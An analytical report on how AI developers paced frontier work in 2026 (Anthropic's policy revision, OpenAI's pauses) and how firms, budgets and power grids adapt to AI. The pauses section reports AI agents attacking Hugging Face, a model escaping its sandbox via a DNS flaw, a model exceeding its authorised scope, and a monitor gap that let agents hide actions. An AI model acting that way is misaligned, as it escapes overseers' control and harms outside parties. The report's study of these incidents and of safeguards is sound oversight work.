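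Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited inconclusive tests and little federal interest in safety rules. The highest levels of protection might also be out of reach for any single company. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

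Critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a view among close observers that the change made AI companies' safety promises worthless. An Anthropic employee defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. But a critic in the post's LessWrong discussion recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

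The defence is correct about the pledge's wording, but the critics have the better argument about its purpose. Outsiders can rely on an advance commitment only if it still holds when the company would rather drop it. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Changing the policy early was more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but it also meant that Anthropic never had to make a large sacrifice to keep the original pledge.

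The new policy does add some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and independent reviewers must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. If the case for continuing depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The board can still change the policy after consulting the trust, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

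### The pauses of 2026

When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored restricted code execution and reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

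No written rule clearly required the first of these pauses. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, was rated High, and the framework requires a halt only at Critical. It does require protection against misbehaving High models in "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether that includes a test. OpenAI had warned in the same document that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get past its sandboxes (sealed environments for running models) and its monitoring, but it did not commit to any response that would have stopped this attack. OpenAI did not monitor every test that used tools, and nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

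OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. If a company sets no threshold or test for acting on such an intention, its managers must decide when it applies.

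Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps went further than its written policy required.

OpenAI's broadest pause followed a second escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the company's DNS settings, which direct internet traffic, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has had a written rule since August that staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The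 rule covered the run that had gone wrong, and managers chose to stop the others as well.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also cut frontier training off from the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

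In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release, so the decision had a written basis, although OpenAI alone judged whether the model met the standard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company still cited GPT-6.1 as a model it was holding back. OpenAI had not stopped developing the series, and AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

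| Pause | Dates | What stopped | Written trigger | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research systems | From July | Frontier models running code or tools with possible internet access | None clear | Much of it resumed under new controls |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Two weeks, before 18 August | Training of the latest models intended for release | None clear | Resumed |
| OpenAI, work on Astra | From 7 August | Activities that did not meet new security controls | Yes, but managers set the scope | Many still paused on 18 August; model released in September |
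| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | In part, because of the possible Critical rating | Resumed |
| Anthropic, riskier environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Some reinforcement learning, and external cyber tests | None known | Training pause over |
| OpenAI, most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation | Only for the run that went wrong | Resumed |
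| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Public release | Yes, but OpenAI judged the result | Held back on 18 November |

On 1 September, OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs. None of these pauses stopped all of the company's AI work, and customers could keep using models already on sale.

OpenAI has also made pauses faster to carry out, and can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, which took nine days in July.

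### Why companies want to slow down together

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If the length of tasks a rival's models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 6% during an 11-day pause, 27% during a six-week pause and eightfold during a year-long pause. Competition is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause to fix a known fault, but a much stronger one to refuse an open-ended halt, such as the one Anthropic's old policy could have required.

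Escape clauses make this worse when several companies have them. If each company may relax its safeguards because a rival has, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this weakening but does not prevent it.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but the other two steps require rivals or governments to take part. An agreement between competitors to slow development could also break competition law unless a government allowed it.

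By 1 December, Anthropic's Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development and, hours later, OpenAI had called for shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. OpenAI argued that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, without it knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic said it had decided to delay initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, independently of any security incident.

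Shared limits require a common measure, and OpenAI suggested using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a continuous scale, but a model can become much more useful without predicting text any better, for instance by learning to reason in steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this and said the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculates them with internal code.

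The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Without an inspector, a company that suspected a rival of cheating would still have to choose between falling behind and breaking its promise.

### Promises and enforceable rules

A company's promise to pause lacks the outside enforcement that kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded. Boeing hoped to have the aircraft flying again within months, but it could not lift the FAA's order itself, and the agency kept the order in force for 20 months. OpenAI ended its broadest pause after 11 days, when it decided that its repairs were sufficient. They may well have been, but nobody outside the company had the power to extend the pause.

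A company can also change who applies its policy. The Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The public can't verify either account, but a regulator with access to the company's staff and records could.

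A regulator would have struggled to match the companies' speed. OpenAI acted on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, and within weeks it had introduced a monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers. A government agency would first need access to the unreleased model, staff able to test it and legal authority to address the danger.

Voluntary commitments and regulation can work together if companies write the technical details and a regulator makes sure they follow them. California's SB 53 partly does this, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document showing how it meets Californian and EU requirements, while its voluntary framework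 also covers practices the law doesn't require (OpenAI, 2026). Karnofsky's two years have now passed, and in the United States a developer can still rewrite its own threshold without a regulator's consent.

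## How companies reorganise work and budgets around AI

An AI developer can pause training within a day because a few managers control the work, but a bank or manufacturer that wants to use AI has to change its budgets and the routines of thousands of people. Companies can adopt AI without waiting for a new law, and many bought AI tools within months of ChatGPT's release. Far fewer have reorganised their work around the tools, and most executives report little effect on their firms so far.

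### Annual budgets

Most large companies set their spending once a year. Suppose a company collects requests in September, approves its budget in December and releases the money in January. If a useful AI model comes out in August, a department can have money for it in five months. If the model comes out in October, the department may have to wait 15 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold in five months and 13-fold in 15. A three-year strategy can add to the delay, because managers have already promised results that depend on the agreed spending.

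The consultancy McKinsey examined how closely spending follows the previous year's, using data from 1990 to 2005 on 1,616 US-listed companies that each operated in at least two industries. The mean correlation between one year's capital and the next was 0.99 for the most rigid third of business units and 0.92 across all industries, according to McKinsey Quarterly. Squaring these correlations suggests that the previous year's capital accounted for roughly 98% of the variation in a year's capital for the most rigid third, and roughly 85% overall.

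Some of this stability is sensible, since a cement division needs more capital than a consulting division every year. *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets* reports that profitability was highest at companies that moved a moderate amount of money between businesses. Budgets can also be more flexible than McKinsey's averages suggest. BCG, a rival consultancy, found no significant correlation between what top performers invested in a business segment one year and what they invested in it the next. Both firms sell advice on strategy, so they benefit when executives worry about rigid budgets.

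Capital budgets are a better guide to spending on slow, expensive projects such as data centres than to spending on AI subscriptions, which a department can often pay for from its operating budget. Subscription bills are hard to predict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that put no spending limit on its developers' AI tools. Spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A 2026 budget set the previous autumn could easily have been several times too low.

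### Google's answer to ChatGPT

A chief executive can override the budget cycle in a crisis, much as a government can use an emergency procedure. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after the release.

Google was this fast because it already had the technology. It had announced LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in May 2021 but had held back from offering it widely. The rush led to a mistake, however. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in Google's own promotional material, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

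Google took much longer to reorganise its researchers. Its two leading AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, had worked separately since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google announced their merger in April 2023 and was still moving teams into the combined group 18 months later.

| Step | Date | Days from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | 68 |
| First members of the public use Bard | 21 March 2023 | 111 |
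| Google announces the merger of Brain and DeepMind | 20 April 2023 | 141 |
| Google announces Gemini, the merged group's main model | 6 December 2023 | 371 |
| More model-building teams move to the merged group | 18 April 2024 | 505 |
| The team behind the Gemini app moves too | 17 October 2024 | 687 |

Google's response therefore took ten weeks or nearly two years, depending on what counts as a response. A product announcement needed a decision by senior management and an existing model. The merger changed who controlled computing power, staff and research priorities.

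### Why electric factories took decades to pay off

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. Homes were no quicker at first, and only 3% had electric lighting in 1899.

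In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it, as History News Network explains. They arranged the machines to suit the engine rather than the order in which people did the work. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first replaced the engine with a single large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but left the work almost unchanged.

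The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then put machines in the order of production, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. Buildings could also be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links this new kind of factory to a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s.

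Owners had good reasons to wait, since a working steam factory was worth running until it wore out and a new one was expensive. *Gains from factory electrification (2025)*, a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified increased productivity and output relative to those who did not. It also links delays in adoption to the need for better power transmission and financial markets, so owners who wanted electricity could not always get it.

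AI spreads more easily than electricity did, because a company can use a new model over its existing internet connection the day it comes out, so the forty years that electrification took are a poor forecast for AI. The order of events in electrification is a more useful comparison. Factory owners first put electricity into their old layouts, and the large gains came only after they changed those layouts.

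### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work can make a company look less productive at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 employees each produce one unit a month, and their company assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. The company still has 100 employees but now produces 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten are building something valuable, but accountants mostly record their wages as a cost rather than counting the better process as an asset.

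If the new process later lets all 100 employees produce 120 units, measured productivity rises to 20% above its starting point. On a chart, the line dips and then climbs in a J shape. Official statistics understate productivity growth while companies make uncounted investments in reorganisation, then overstate it when those investments pay off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if such investments related to computer hardware and software were counted.

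The J-curve theory is easy to misuse, because a company that has wasted its money on AI has the same high costs and lack of gains as one at the bottom of the curve. Executives can always say they are at the bottom. They are more believable if they can point to a process they have changed and a measure that has begun to improve, such as the time it takes to handle an insurance claim.

### How many companies use AI

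The best long-running figures for the United States come from a Census Bureau survey. Every two weeks the bureau contacts 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each answers about once every 12 weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

The bureau originally asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping, and 17.3% said yes. The jump from 10% to 17.3% mostly reflects the new wording, so combining the two series would overstate how quickly businesses took up AI.

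Under the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 24.6% in the survey of 21 September to 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large companies are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

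Companies have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later, slightly below the autumn figure. Many firms seem to be following a plan rather than ignoring the technology.

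Other surveys give far higher figures because they sample different people. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

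McKinsey's annual survey shows a gap between AI use and financial results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,719 responses collected in May and June. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and eight in ten said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% attributed any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% later reported that it had.

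| Source | Measure | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | US businesses, in producing goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | US businesses, in any business function | 17.3% |
| Bonney and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Census Bureau, September to October 2026 | US businesses, in any business function | 24.6% |
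| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | Respondents' organisations worldwide | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey sells help with AI projects, so it gains if executives conclude that they need to do more. The flat earnings figure is fairly credible because it does not help McKinsey sell AI. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% come from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The Census figures are better for estimating how many businesses use AI, while McKinsey's are more useful for comparing its own respondents from year to year.

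### When coding becomes five times faster

Software companies were among the first to use AI heavily, and their records show why faster tasks may not make whole projects much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and 70 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If AI makes coding five times faster, coding takes 6 days instead of 30. The project now takes 76 days, so it is only about 1.3 times faster.

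Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole project when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If coding takes 30% of the time, even instant coding would make the project only 1.43 times faster.

| Change | Days | Speed of the whole project |
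|---|---|---|
| Coding five times faster | 76 | 1.32 times |
| Coding takes no time | 70 | 1.43 times |
| Everything except coding twice as fast | 65 | 1.54 times |
| Coding five times faster and everything else twice as fast | 41 | 2.44 times |

The calculation assumes that people finish each stage before starting the next and that the other 70 days stay the same. If faster coding produces more code, and reviewing and testing it takes 24 extra days, the company saves no time.

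Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have used AI privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

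The researchers used the autocomplete results to estimate how well AI output can replace human effort at later stages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means AI output is a poor substitute. At zero, a company would need AI output and human effort in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The estimate comes from a very simplified model, but the underlying pattern appears in each generation of tools.

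The study mostly covers public projects, so it misses software that companies build for internal use, and it cannot measure quality directly. Developers may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a tool without AI, and found that developers who adopted it saved 23% more batches of code changes in the long run. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the AI effect, but probably not most of it.

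### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the announcement, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

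The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other estimates of the average effect ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the lowest were statistically weak. Gains at most firms are likely to be smaller, because this company had an unlimited tool budget and keen managers.

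Reviewers became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company responded by automating much of the checking. Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% by the end, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

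Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But some faults take years to appear, and staff may understand less of the code they maintain. If so, the company has the reverse of a J-curve, with immediate gains and later losses.

The two coding studies suggest different reasons why gains grow over time, and the reason affects how much a company loses by waiting. He and colleagues found that developers submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months of AI use and twice as many after nine, which could mean that practice matters. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect among the first users of Claude Code stayed roughly level until Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and then rose sharply. A late company can buy much of the gain if it comes mostly from better models, but also has to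 spend months learning if it comes mostly from practice. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and when they tested an invented release date, they found as large an effect as for the real ones.

### Are new and redesigned firms faster?

Older companies seem to face more obstacles to using AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI increased output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Electrification followed a similar course, because expanding industries were already building new plants and could design them around electric motors.

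Large companies use AI more than small ones. Willison shows that in Census data from October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, well above the national figure. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Big companies have slow budget procedures, but they also have specialists and money to spend.

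The evidence for redesigning whole processes is promising but weak. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group was small and judged its own results. Profitable companies can also afford more redesign, so their success may have preceded it. The finding is consistent with the history of electric factories, but a company would need to compare redesigned and unchanged teams to know how much the redesign contributed.

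New entrants have no old processes to replace, and AI has made it quicker for them to launch products, but they still have to find customers. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces and found a broad increase since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may have been worse, or people may need more time to find them.

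## Building data centres and power supply on multi-year plans

New AI models spread quickly only because cloud companies have already built the data centres that run them. A data centre is a building full of computers, with its own cooling equipment and usually a connection to the electricity grid. Cloud companies can approve tens of billions of dollars for new data centres in a single quarter. But the grid and the factories that make transformers and turbines cannot expand that quickly, so most of the delay comes after the decision to build.

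### Current lead times

A data centre cannot open until its slowest component is ready. Suppose the building takes two years, a transformer two and a half, and a new power line six. A developer who starts all three at once could open after six years, even if the building took only one. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for Congress, notes that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than data centres.

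The International Energy Agency estimated construction times for data centres and power lines in *Energy and AI* (2025). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks the wait for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, and Micron, which makes memory chips, publish their production plans. PJM runs the largest US grid, serving more than 65 million people. It described its study times in a November filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

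| Item | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years | International Energy Agency, April 2025 |
| High-voltage power line | 4 to 8 years | International Energy Agency, April 2025 |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Gas power plant | 1 to 3 years, depending on permits and equipment | Lawson and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Gas turbine, new order | About 4 years | GE Vernova's order book, December 2025 |
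| Memory chip plant | 2 to 4 years | Micron's plans for Idaho and New York, December 2025 |
| Grid connection study in PJM | About 2 years, or 1 under a proposed process | The Vanguard USA, November 2026 |

GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved, and to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so its backlog equals about four years of production at that rate. A developer can build a gas plant in one to three years only if it already has a turbine or can find one without joining that queue. For a grid connection, after the connection study shows which parts of the grid need upgrading, someone still has to build the upgrades.

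### Spending plans and utility plans

In February 2026 Amazon told investors it would spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. By the end of July Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Taking the midpoints of Alphabet's ranges, the two companies added $40 billion, or about a tenth, in under six months. After the first quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

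Some of that money goes to higher prices for components rather than more capacity. If every turbine factory is already running at full speed, bidding more mostly changes who gets the next turbine. Supply grows only when manufacturers add production lines, and they have reason to hesitate. They expanded for a boom in American gas plants around 2000, and orders collapsed soon afterwards.

Electricity companies plan much more slowly than cloud companies. Many US utilities publish a 10- to 20-year plan every two or three years, and regulators typically change the prices utilities may charge every few years. The grid operator PJM designed its main auction to secure generating capacity three years before customers need it. A cloud company may therefore revise its spending several times before a utility updates its plan.

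Utilities have good reason to be cautious, because they recover the cost of a power station from customers over decades, and a planned data centre may never open. PJM's 2025 forecast showed peak demand growing by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. But according to Lawson and colleagues, Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the US data centre capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. Many grid operators lowered their forecasts for summer 2026 because large users were connecting more slowly than planned, though the body that monitors grid reliability still expected peak demand to be 11 gigawatts higher than in 2025.

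### How much to order in advance

A buyer facing a long lead time has to order for the demand it expects on delivery. If demand grows by a fraction g each year and the lead time is L years, the buyer needs (1 + g)^L times today's capacity. With a three-year lead time and demand that doubles every year, the buyer orders eight times today's capacity. If demand turns out to grow by only 40% a year, the buyer needs about 2.7 times today's capacity, and the rest of the order is excess.

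| Lead time | Order if demand doubles yearly | Need if demand grows 40% yearly | Share of the order left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.4 times | 30% |
| 2 years | 4 times | 2.0 times | 51% |
| 3 years | 8 times | 2.7 times | 66% |
| 5 years | 32 times | 5.4 times | 83% |

If a buyer orders eight times today's capacity and demand grows only 40% a year, demand will not catch up until more than three years after delivery, when many of the chips would be outdated. Ordering too little can be just as large a mistake. A buyer who orders 2.7 times today's capacity and then sees demand double every year can serve only about a third of its customers' needs.

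Ordering capacity that may sit idle can still be sensible. Suppose both growth rates are equally likely, and each unit of capacity costs $1 and earns $3 if customers use it. Each unit beyond the first 2.7 has an even chance of being used, so it earns $1.50 on average, and the buyer should order all eight. If a unit earned only $1.50 when used, the average would be 75 cents, less than its cost, and the buyer should stop at 2.7. Companies that expect high profits from AI therefore have a reason to risk idle capacity, but households that help pay for an unused power line get none of those profits.

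Demand for electricity is growing more slowly than in either scenario. A Department of Energy study estimated that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and would use 521 to 843 by 2030. That implies growth of 18% to 28% a year, so a utility planning three years ahead would need to supply data centres with 1.6 to 2.1 times as much power. Demand for computing can grow faster than demand for power because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An analysis for an environmental group argued that such forecasts tend to be too high.

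### Ways to wait less or lose less

Some buyers hold a place in the queue for turbines by paying manufacturers a non-refundable deposit for a production slot. If plans for the data centre change, the buyer loses only the deposit. Prepayment can also give a manufacturer the confidence to expand, much as advance purchases did for COVID-19 vaccine makers.

A developer can also order different parts at different times. Electrical transformers last for decades and take years to arrive, so a developer might order enough for its high forecast. Chips are riskier to stockpile because better ones come out almost every year, and export rules can suddenly close a market. The developer can order enough chips for its low forecast and add more later, as long as the chipmaker has reserved some capacity for it.

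By early September 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had turned a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Musk said the work took 122 days. The grid could not supply enough power, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. A 150-megawatt substation opened only in May 2025, about eight months after the chips were running.

Building so quickly also affected nearby residents, who complained about air pollution from turbines that had no air permit. Local officials said temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of the turbines. The project shows that a determined company can build in months, but it relied on an empty factory, and most places would not let a developer run that many turbines before getting a permit.

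According to Lawson and colleagues, about a quarter of planned data centre capacity would use on-site power plants, but by mid-2026 only 2 gigawatts of on-site power was running, or 2.2% of what developers had announced. Other developers look for existing plants. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart in 2028.

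Data centres can also connect sooner if they agree to use less power on request. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, and planners worry mainly about a few very hot afternoons and cold nights. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts and demand peaks at 98. A new group of data centres using 5 gigawatts would push the peak 3 gigawatts over the limit, but if the owners can cut their use by 3 gigawatts at those times, they do not have to wait for a new power station. They could delay some computing or switch to backup generators, although diesel generators pollute the air nearby. Google says it can do this only up to a point, because some services, such as Search and those its hospital customers use, need constant power.

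### Federal rules for connecting large users

The Department of Energy asked FERC on 23 October 2025 to write rules for connecting large electricity users faster, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The public sent more than 3,500 pages of comments (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026). FERC then decided against a national rule, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said that separate orders would bring lasting reform "much more expeditiously" (McGuireWoods, 2026).

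The orders did not change any rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. The operators filed their proposals in November, and FERC still has to approve them. PJM wants to study data centres and new power plants together in a 12-month process, which it says would be twice as fast as the current one.

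| Step towards PJM's faster process | Date | Days from the department's request |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's order | 18 June 2026 | 238 |
| PJM's proposal | 16 November 2026 | 389 |
| Requested start of new types of service | 16 March 2027 | 509 |
| First applications for the faster study | Late November 2027 | About 760 |
| First studies finished, if on schedule | Late 2028 | About 1,130 |

Even if FERC approves everything on time, the first developers to use the faster process will get their results about three years after the department's request. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, had its own proposal ready and did not have to wait for the national process. FERC approved the pool's faster study process in January 2026 and, in June, a service that lets large users connect early if they accept interruptions.

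The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that FERC's approach will work, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026). They argue that grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that developers will keep finding ways around the queue. FERC saved time by having the operators draft the rules, but that also gave them the first chance to shape the rules for their own markets.

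The November proposals offer faster connections under stricter conditions. Under PJM's early-connection services, a customer would have to cut its demand within five minutes of being told to. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). New England's operator would require customers that want uninterrupted service to bring new power supply.

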